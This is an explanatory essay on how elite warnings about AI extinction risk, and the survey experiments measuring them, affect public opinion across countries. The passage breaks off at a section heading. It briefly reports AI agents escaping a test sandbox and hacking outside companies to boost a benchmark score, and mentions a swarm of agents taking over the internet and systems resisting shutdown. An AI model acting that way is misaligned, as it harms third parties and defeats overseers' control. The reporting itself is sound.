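# How elite warnings about AI catastrophe shape public risk perception across countries

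## The warnings, and how public concern is measured

An elite warning about AI is a public statement by a prominent scientist, executive or laboratory employee that AI could cause a catastrophe. Since 2023, such statements have come from Nobel laureates, the heads of the largest AI companies and more than a thousand of those companies' staff. The most serious warnings are about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently strips humanity of control over its future. Commentators often contrast this with immediate harms, which AI already causes or could soon cause, such as bias, misinformation and job loss.

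Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give a typical version of the reasoning behind the gravest warnings in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. An AI system's behaviour emerges from automated training, so engineers can neither read off its goals nor set them reliably. Many companies aim to build systems that surpass people at every mental task. If such a system's goals left no room for human survival, it could permanently disempower people, perhaps to stop them building a rival or only as a side effect. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of such systems, but milder forms of the worry are common in the field. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform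 humans at all tasks.

### From the pause letter to the speed limit

The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, but the current run of warnings began in March 2023, four months after the launch of ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter signed by more than 1,000 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk. They warned of "profound risks to society and humanity", including propaganda, lost jobs and the loss of control over civilisation. They asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but no laboratory did. Some supposed signers denied any involvement, according to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*.

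Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published the one-sentence CAIS statement. Its signers held that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of the three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement proposes no policy, which probably helps explain why people with opposing views on policy could sign it. Scher and colleagues quote two signers' estimates of the risk. Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Amodei gave a 10 to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation.

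In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a new statement on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. More than 800 people had signed by launch day, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), and the dangers they named ranged from mass unemployment to the erosion of human control. The count later passed 50,000. The Center for AI Safety called the signers the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety, with five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians of left and right. They went much further than a six-month pause, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Neither of the 2023 texts had included a condition about public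 opinion.

Most of the 2026 warnings came from inside the AI companies, and they followed an accident. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman paused model training and said that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The next day, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported the number of signers. By 2 August there were 1,324, among whom Willison (2026) singled out Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left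 to start a rival company.

The employees wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of AI, and that there was "a real risk" that progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said competition kept any single company or country from slowing down alone. In a request that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development deliberately, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

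A blunter warning came in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). That report dates the posts to Tuesday 8 September, but other accounts put them a day earlier or later, which matters slightly when comparing polls from before and after.

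Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that this time senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence (making it reliably pursue the goals people intend). Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Huxiu's *多位AI研究人员警告人工智能可能带来灭绝风险* (2026), a Chinese report, counts seven insiders in all who spoke up within four days and notes that Coxon gave up company shares about two months before they would have vested.

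On 12 September Amodei joined in with an essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for a change of mind. AI's growing ability to build its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement, had made progress drastically faster since the summer. And the July break-out suggested that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with equally bad goals might take over the entire internet. The essay proposed three steps:

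- outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, to which Anthropic committed at once;
- common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries;
- an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify it.

Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly agreed that AI development should slow down.

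On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. The speed limit is a waiting period during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14. The Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), links the difference to investor pressure and the race between laboratories. Anthropic also delayed the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

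The same essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and the September one says the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time. So an executive who publicly puts the chance of civilisational disaster at 10 to 25% opposes the remedy proposed in the best-known early warning. Readers persuaded of the danger still have to choose among a pause, a prohibition, a speed limit and better tools.

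### The opposing voices

Some prominent people think the danger is not real. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Hinton, told the BBC in 2023 that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, calls the extinction warning nonsense, according to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026). President Donald Trump responded to the September warnings by blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.

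The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender objected in 2023 that talk of the end of humanity is hype and that AI's actual harms deserve the attention. An editorial in *Nature* made a similar argument that year. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call this view the distraction hypothesis. They add that it often comes with a suspicion that extinction talk suits the technology companies. Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's main AI research group, said in 2023 that large firms stoke fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with freely available models.

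Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, accepts more of the warning but still distrusts the people giving it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He argues that the industry should not set the pace. The security specialists Hall interviewed for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* also take the recorded incidents seriously, but as grounds for tighter oversight rather than panic. Both sides have money at stake, since Huang's company sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. Whether the public believes the speakers are sincere is a separate, empirical question.

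### Five measures of concern

Headlines about public "concern" draw on at least five kinds of survey question. The sample questions below are illustrations.

| Measure | What it captures | A question of that kind |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated likelihood | How probable a person thinks the outcome is | How likely is it that AI causes human extinction within 50 years? |
| Severity | How bad the outcome would be if it came | If people lost control of AI, how serious would the consequences be? |
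| Worry | A feeling, which may not follow the estimate | How worried are you about AI? |
| Salience | How readily the issue comes to mind and how high it ranks | What is the most important problem facing the country? |
| Support for action | What a person wants done | Should the government ban superintelligent AI? |

Likelihood and severity together make up what psychologists call risk perception. Worry, salience and policy support can vary independently of it. A person may put the chance of extinction at 5%, feel no dread and never raise the subject, yet favour a ban because 5% is far too high. Someone else may worry a lot about AI because it threatens their job. Salience changes most easily. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81* that AI risk had soared in public salience after Coxon's posts. They were describing attention, which can surge while estimates of the danger stay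 the same.

In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies. They found that the vast majority of the public-opinion questions ask what people think about AI, while far fewer ask what they feel or do. They also warn that results depend heavily on how a question frames the issue.

Hoes and Gilardi's first study asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes, and they came to suspect that the answers mixed likelihood with impact. They later asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred, both on a scale from 1 to 10. Their American respondents rated existential risks as much less likely than immediate ones, but about equal in impact. Depending on which result it used, a newspaper could report that the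 public dismisses catastrophe or that the public takes it as seriously as bias or job loss. The impact ratings are odd, because few people on reflection would call a catastrophe for all humanity no worse than misinformation. Perhaps a ten-point scale leaves too little room at the top, or perhaps people rate the impact without picturing the outcome.

Question wording can affect even specialists' answers. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites, the typical estimate of the chance that AI advances cause human extinction or something similarly severe was 5%. When the question specified that the cause would be humanity losing control of advanced AI, the typical estimate was 10%. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Naming a mechanism probably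 made the outcome easier to imagine. If a poll finds twice as much fear as last year's, the increase may therefore be due only to a change in the question.

### How a survey experiment works

Polls measure how worried people are. To learn whether a warning caused that worry, researchers use a survey experiment, which randomly assigns respondents to see different material before they all answer the same questions. Suppose a pollster recruits 2,000 adults and randomly assigns half to read the CAIS statement and the other half, the control group, to read a passage of the same length about gardening. Everyone then estimates the chance, from 0 to 100, that AI wipes out humanity this century. Because assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in age, politics and earlier fears. If the average answer is 24 among those who read the statement and 19 in the control group, the treatment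 effect is 5 points.

That figure measures how much a warning changes people's concern, not how concerned they are overall. People who have heard a warning many times may be very worried and yet show almost no treatment effect, because they learn nothing new from hearing it again. Concern may rise sharply among people new to the idea and still be low afterward.

Some of the 5 points may also be a demand effect, in which respondents change their answers to match what they guess the researcher hopes to find. Someone who has just read that AI threatens extinction, and is then asked about extinction, can guess which answer the researcher wants. Researchers try to limit this by hiding the key question among others, by asking it again some days later, or by asking people to do something, such as sign a petition, so that pleasing the researcher takes a little effort.

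The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi use the same design with a larger sample of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines about existential threats, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and the control group read no headlines. In the third study, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause such catastrophes by 0.25 on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale in the same study, the rise was 0.31, which is proportionally about half as large, and it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Because the control group read nothing, a comparison with it cannot show whether the headlines changed participants' views or participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

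### Which countries count as lower-income

Most of this evidence comes from rich countries. Dreksler and colleagues describe the Global South as "starkly underrepresented" in surveys about AI and note that people in India and China are often more optimistic about the technology than Americans or Britons. Comparisons of countries by wealth usually use the World Bank's classification, which sorts economies each July into low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high income by gross national income per person. In the July 2025 list, the high-income group began above $13,935 a year.

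On that list, India and Nigeria were in the lower-middle group, and Brazil and China were in the upper-middle group. The term "lower-income countries" covers every country below the high-income line, so it includes all four, though they differ widely. China was only a few hundred dollars below the line, close enough that a later revision could move it above. Unlike Nigeria, China also has companies that build some of the world's most capable AI models.

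## How a warning might change a belief

A warning has to get past several obstacles before it changes the answers in a poll. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the American political scientist John Zaller named three conditions: a person must receive the message, accept it, and have it in mind when the pollster asks. Political scientists call this the Receive-Accept-Sample model. It rests on four axioms, which Magazinnik, in *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, reproduces for students:

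- **Reception.** The more a person engages with an issue, the more likely they are to encounter and understand messages about it.
- **Resistance.** People tend to resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict.
- **Accessibility.** The more recently a person has thought about something, the faster it comes to mind.
- **Response.** People answer a survey question by averaging whatever considerations come to mind at that moment.

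The last two axioms imply that many people have no fixed opinion for a poll to measure. Suppose a person has three reassuring thoughts about AI and one alarming one, and answers with whichever comes to mind first. That person would sound worried a quarter of the time. After a week of news about extinction warnings, they may have two more alarming thoughts and sound worried half the time. When the coverage fades, the older thoughts come to mind more often again and the answers drift back, although the person never rejected the warning.

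### When prominent people agree, and when they split

The first two axioms have opposing effects on people who follow politics closely. These people hear more warnings, but they are also better at spotting which ones come from the other side. The invented figures below illustrate the result. In the "agree" columns, all the prominent people a listener trusts endorse the warning, while in the "split" columns, the leaders of the listener's own party dismiss it.

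| Attention to politics | Receive the warning | Accept it (agree) | Persuaded (agree) | Accept it (split) | Persuaded (split) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 90% | 18% | 90% | 18% |
| Middle | 60% | 90% | 54% | 60% | 36% |
| High | 90% | 90% | 81% | 20% | 18% |

The most attentive people change their beliefs most when leaders agree. If leaders split, these people follow their own party, and those who pay moderate attention change most. The least attentive hardly change in either case because they seldom hear the warning.

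*The mainstream and polarization effects* (Zaller, 1992) describes a case of elite agreement. In late summer 1971 President Richard Nixon broke sharply with his administration's policy by announcing wage and price controls, and commentators across the political spectrum welcomed them. Support among Republican activists rose from 37% to 82% almost overnight, while the public became about 10 points more favourable over the following weeks. Democratic activists barely changed, since they had already tended to favour controls. The case fits the model but does not isolate the effect of agreement, because the Republican activists were also following their party's leader.

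In *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, Guisinger and Saunders (2016) separated the two influences with nine survey experiments on international issues, from climate change to the rise of China. They attributed the same expert view to Republican experts, Democratic experts or experts with no party. On issues that had not yet divided the parties' voters, and where many people did not share the experts' view, every version changed opinion, even when the experts belonged to the opposing party. On polarised issues, people resisted the unaffiliated experts, and only messages from partisans had an effect, which was to widen the divide between the parties' voters.

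AI does not yet look fully polarised in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the parties' supporters differ over regulation but not in how concerned they are. There are signs of a split, however. In a reputation poll Axios (2026) published in May, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from a 1-point gap in 2024, although the gap for Anthropic was still 1 point. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a study by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues, who found that North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects tend to follow existing political divides. Politicians could easily exploit this tendency.

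Scientists who aren't identified with a party can probably still persuade Americans in both parties. If President Trump's dismissal of the September warnings becomes the settled Republican position, Zaller's model predicts that Republicans who follow politics closely will turn against the warnings first.

Zaller later came to think the 1992 book had claimed too much. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) maintains that the core model "remains sound", but that the opinions it explains matter less than the book suggested. Voters adopt their leaders' positions in surveys, then give those positions little weight when they vote. Some strong opinions, such as hatred of taxes, owe little to leaders, and politicians often follow those opinions. Zaller also dropped the idea that science-minded elites are the main source of new party policies, and gave that role to interest groups and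 activists. On this view, a scientist's warning might raise the number of people who tell pollsters they want AI regulated without causing any politician to lose votes.

### The warning as evidence

The listeners in Zaller's model seldom ask whether a message is true. A different approach treats the warning as evidence and works out how far a rational listener should change their mind. The tool is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in the form of odds:

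odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that the speaker would give this warning if the danger were real, divided by the chance that they would give it if the danger were not real.

A listener might start by putting the risk at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. A scientist then gives a warning that the listener thinks was 60% likely if the danger is real and 20% likely if it is not. The warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, so the odds triple to 3 to 19, or about 14%. If the listener instead thinks the scientist would probably have given the warning anyway, with a 90% chance if the danger is real and 75% if it is not, the odds are multiplied by only 1.2 and the listener ends at about 6%.

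The argument over the speakers' motives is therefore partly about this ratio. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) point out in *Persuasion* that much of the information people act on comes from someone with an interest in the outcome, and scholars have long disagreed about whether that makes it useless. If Andrew Ng is right that large firms talk about extinction to hold back competitors, an executive's warning has a ratio close to 1. Jacob Coxon's resignation should count for more, because an insincere person would be unlikely to give up company shares. But even a sincere warning has a ratio close to 1 if the speaker would have come to fear AI whether or not it was dangerous. Surveys can measure how far people trust scientists and executives, but a listener also needs some idea of how often such people are right.

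Denials count as evidence too. If Yann LeCun is half as likely to dismiss the danger if it is real as if it isn't, the listener multiplies the odds by 0.5. After the scientist's warning and LeCun's denial, the odds are 1.5 to 19, or a probability of about 7%.

Under Bayes' rule, a warning with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a belief of 0.1% to 0.3%, 5% to 14%, 50% to 75%, and 90% to 96%. In a survey experiment, the treatment effect in percentage points is therefore largest among people who start somewhere in the middle, even if everyone finds the warning equally convincing. Two countries can show different treatment effects just because their people started from different beliefs.

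### Why ten signatures are not ten warnings

Suppose ten scientists sign a statement and each signature, taken alone, has a ratio of 3. The ratios can be multiplied only if the signers reached their views independently. Multiplying them gives 59,049, which would take the listener from 5% to more than 99.9%. Almost nobody reacts to an open letter that way, and they are right not to, because the people who sign statements about AI have often read the same papers and heard the same arguments, sometimes from one another. If the other nine would sign whenever the first one did, their names add nothing and the listener should stay at 14%. If the ten are worth two independent judgements, the odds are 9 to 19, or 32%.

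Extra signatures have some value when each signer has checked the reasoning, because they are less likely to have all made the same slip. They don't protect against a mistake in the sources the signers share. The number of people who declined also matters. Ten signatures would be impressive if twelve people were invited to sign, but not if ten thousand were.

The same reasoning applies to the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier". They see things the public cannot, but many of them work at the same few companies and had just learned of the same accident, so a few dozen signatures might have conveyed nearly as much as the full list.

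Ordinary readers do not seem to make this correction. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave Americans invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group also read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one, but the optimistic articles all cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. On a 100-point scale, the first group was 15 points more confident in the optimistic view than the third, and the second group was 13 points more confident than the third. Readers had noticed the repetition, since they could generally identify which experts the articles had cited. The result was much the same when the texts were essays by students, who could not have checked the claims themselves.

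*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) also found, in separate experiments, that many people count the same information twice, so their beliefs swing too far as a story is retold. The readers in the Japan experiment have a partial excuse, because nobody told them whether the four experts had worked from separate data. Still, the pattern suggests that a hundred reports of one resignation could persuade people almost as well as several unconnected resignations.

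Under Bayes' rule, a listener who changes their belief after a warning keeps the new belief until further evidence arrives, and learns nothing from hearing the same warning again. In Zaller's model, the warning's effect fades as other matters come to mind, and repeating the warning revives it. An experiment that questions people only straight after the warning cannot show which is closer to the truth, but questioning them again some weeks later can help.

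### Expert agreement as a gateway

Psychologists who study climate communication have proposed a gateway belief model, in which learning that experts agree changes a person's own beliefs and level of worry, and those changes then raise support for policy.

*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) reports the original test, on 1,104 Americans. Participants estimated what share of climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change. Most then saw some version of the message that 97% agree, and everyone estimated again at the end of the survey. Across the whole sample, the average estimate rose from 67% to 80%. On scales from 0 to 100, belief in climate change, belief in its human cause and worry each rose by about 4 points, while support for public action rose by 1.7. The Cambridge Social Decision-Making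 Lab's *Gateway Belief Model* describes this pattern of smaller changes in attitudes than in perceived agreement as part of the theory.

Those before-and-after changes include people who saw no message. Multiplying the paper's estimates of the strength of each link in the chain gives the effect of the message itself on support, which is about half a point. The researchers accept that even their experiment may overstate the effect outside it, where people hear conflicting claims, though they expect repeated messages to do more than a single one.

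Kahan (2017), in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, reanalysed the data and argued that they do not support the model's conclusions. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2017) replied in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* that the message did change key beliefs, that its effect on policy support was always meant to be indirect, and that a large replication supported their findings. Part of the difficulty is that the researchers randomised only the message. The first link is therefore well established, but the evidence for the later links is that people who changed one answer also tended to change another, which could have other causes.

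Independent evidence also supports the first link. Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, tested 696 psychology students in New Zealand. Reading that 97% of climate scientists agree raised the students' average estimate of that agreement from 79% to 92%, and the higher estimate in turn strengthened their own belief in climate change. But Kerr and Wilson list several earlier studies in which people changed their view of what experts think and kept their own opinion. Other researchers have since tested similar messages in 27 countries.

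Another group of students in the same experiment read that 63% of climate scientists agree, and their average estimate fell from 79% to 67%. That result is more relevant to AI, where researchers do not agree at anything like the 97% level. For example, 38% of surveyed AI researchers saw a serious risk of disaster. Learning that figure would lead people to revise upward if they had assumed that only a few eccentrics worry, and downward if they had taken the CAIS statement for the view of the whole field. An open letter lists the people who agree with it but not how many do not, so it may create an impression of consensus that an accurate survey would weaken.

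*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew more about AI safety concepts were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23). One such concept is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek the same means, such as resources or protection from being switched off. The correlation could arise because learning the arguments makes experts worry, or because experts who already worry are more likely to learn them.

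Even real agreement among experts can fail to persuade, because people may wonder how the experts came to agree. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) asked Americans what they would believe if 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99% of climate scientists agreed. Among participants given no other information, belief in human-caused climate change rose on average by 0.24 points for each extra point of agreement. But as agreement rose, participants on average rated the scientists as both more skilled and more biased. About a quarter of participants believed less as agreement grew, and the step from 97 to 99% lowered belief in more than half of them. A short account of the long history of climate science raised belief by about 2 points beyond the effect of consensus. Scientists who warn about AI have a much shorter record, and their critics already accuse them of sharing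 a financial motive.

At least one paper has tested the gateway model on AI, though with a positive message rather than a warning. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which consensus messages increased support for AI research. The messages worked indirectly, by leading people to perceive more agreement, which made their beliefs more favourable and gave them hope. This suggests that expert agreement can influence opinion about AI, and that companies promoting the technology can use the same method as the people warning against it.

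### From the people reached to the whole country

A survey experiment puts the message in front of everyone in the treatment group. Outside the experiment a warning reaches only some people, so its effect on a country has two parts:

national change = share of people reached × average change among those reached

The formula assumes that people whom the warning does not reach keep their views. The figures in this example are invented:

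| | Share reached | Average change among those reached | National change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer country | 30% | 6 points | 1.8 points |
| Richer country | 70% | 4 points | 2.8 points |

People in the poorer country might change their beliefs more because the idea is new to them, but fewer of them follow the media that carry it. A survey experiment would therefore find a larger effect in the poorer country, while national polls before and after the warning would show a larger change in the richer one. Both results would be correct, because the experiment measures the effect on people shown the warning, while the polls include people it never reached. The warning would have to reach about 47% of people in the poorer country to match the richer country's 2.8-point change.

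Researchers also use the formula in reverse. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a 1998 experiment in New Haven in which canvassers tried to visit randomly chosen households before an election. Turnout was 47.2% in the households assigned a visit and 44.8% in the others, a difference of 2.4 points. The canvassers reached only 27% of their assigned households, so dividing 2.4 by 0.27 gives an effect of about 9 points on the people they met.

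A canvasser cannot win over someone who was going to vote anyway, so DellaVigna and Gentzkow then divide the effect by the share of people who would not otherwise have voted. They call the result the persuasion rate, and in New Haven it was 15.6%. Likewise, if 80% of a country already supports an AI rule, a warning that adds 2 points among those it reaches has persuaded a tenth of the people it could have persuaded. The rate is only a rough guide. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual calculation often overstates how many people a message persuades.

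Zaller's reception axiom also implies that the people a warning reaches follow public affairs more closely than others do, and they may be easier or harder to persuade. The average effect from a survey experiment on the whole population can therefore be the wrong number to use in the formula, particularly where the audience for such news is small and highly educated.

Large audience figures can make a warning's effect on world opinion look larger than it is. Coxon's posts reached about 100 million people overnight, a little over 1% of the world's population. If all of them had raised their estimate of the risk by 10 percentage points, the world average would have risen by about a tenth of a point.

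## Experiments that expose people to warnings

The best evidence on how warnings affect readers comes from three survey experiments that Hoes and Gilardi ran between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Nobody could take part twice. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and the researchers balanced each sample by gender and political ideology.

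Each treatment group read five headlines, which Hoes and Gilardi based on real news headlines and their opening lines. They had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts about extinction would differ from the others in content but not in tone. They also registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies before collecting the answers, which made it harder to pick out a favorable comparison afterwards.

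Respondents rated AI's capability of causing each outcome, or the outcome's likelihood and impact. The third study combined all three ratings. The table shows the effects that Hoes and Gilardi report for the existential headlines, compared with a control group that read no headlines.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | P value | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
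| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
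| Likelihood, immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | under 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one step while the rest stay put. The effect is modest, but it was nearly the same size in two separate samples more than four months apart. All the effects reported for existential risks concern capability, a measure that Hoes and Gilardi suspected mixed likelihood with impact. A reader who learned from the headlines that AI could in principle cause a catastrophe, but didn't think one was any more likely, might have given the same answers.

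The result on the ten-point scale is weaker. A P value is the chance of finding a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. That threshold suits a single test, but the third study had 24 hypotheses. If all of them were false and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. Researchers therefore raise each P value to allow for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies it by that number, which would turn 0.04 into 0.96. Hoes and Gilardi's milder adjustment raises it to 0.25, still far above 0.05. The headlines may still have had an effect on this scale. The estimate is in the same direction as the other two, but it is too imprecise to be strong evidence on its own.

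These experiments tested the effect of a story about AI rather than the authority of a speaker. No experiment gave one group a warning under Geoffrey Hinton's name and another group the same warning unsigned, so the results don't measure how much a famous name adds. They come closer to measuring how people react when they scroll past a series of alarming news stories.

### Do extinction warnings crowd out other worries?

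If the distraction hypothesis is right about ordinary people, reading about extinction should make them take bias, misinformation and job loss less seriously. But six of the seven effects on immediate harms in the table are positive. The only one that is clearly significant after correction is a rise of 0.18 in the first study, which runs against the hypothesis because people who had read about extinction became slightly more inclined to think AI could cause everyday harm too. Perhaps being alarmed about one danger made them more worried about the others.

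The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred. Its adjusted P value of 0.051 is practically the same strength of evidence as 0.049, so just missing the usual threshold is a poor reason to dismiss it. The larger third study gives a better reason for doubt. It found an effect of +0.11, with a margin of error, calculated from its P value, of about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42.

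The second study differed from the third in that half its participants were British and each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind rather than all of them. The plain average of the two studies' estimates is about −0.15 on a ten-point scale, so a slight loss of concern remains possible. Whichever headlines they read, respondents still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that people can discuss distant dangers without automatically losing sight of current ones.

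Many critics worry that extinction stories use up political attention, which a rating scale cannot measure. Respondents can rate every danger highly, but parliaments have limited time for AI legislation and newspapers have limited space. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies avoid regulation by flooding the debate with potential future risks, whereas cigarette makers in the 1950s sowed doubt about the science. If so, the companies are distracting legislators and journalists, and the public's ratings might not change at all. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants in their first two studies to rank dangers, which forces a choice, but their published test of the hypothesis uses the ratings. They have good evidence that extinction stories don't make the public indifferent to immediate harms, but it is still unclear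 whether the stories use up political attention.

### Fearful and hopeful warnings

In a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger compared frightening warnings with ones that present the danger as manageable, using a survey experiment with 1,200 Americans. One group served as a control, and the other three each read a different article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. The fearful article contained only this warning. The hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce the risk, and a mixed version moved from fear to hope.

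The fearful article raised perceived existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of the fearful article's readers chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group. They were a third as likely as the control group to choose 1. Readers found the fearful article less credible, which somewhat reduced its effect.

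The articles' effects ranked differently when Roniger asked about policy. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful one increased it most, though the differences among the three were small enough to be chance. Readers of the hopeful article were more inclined to think that regulation would work. The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt hopeful were less supportive of a pause. This may be because wanting a pause requires only a belief that AI is dangerous, while wanting a regulator also requires some faith in regulators.

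That explanation goes further than the design allows. Roniger randomised the articles, not the emotions, so the claim that fear or hope produced a given answer has the same weakness as the later links in the gateway belief model. Roniger also used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of an article could have made the difference, as one reader of the results pointed out. Roniger admits to having tested too many things without firm hypotheses and, when a reader asked for advice, was reluctant to base recommendations on this study alone. The safest finding is that all three articles increased support for regulation relative to the control group.

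### Why persuaded people may not act

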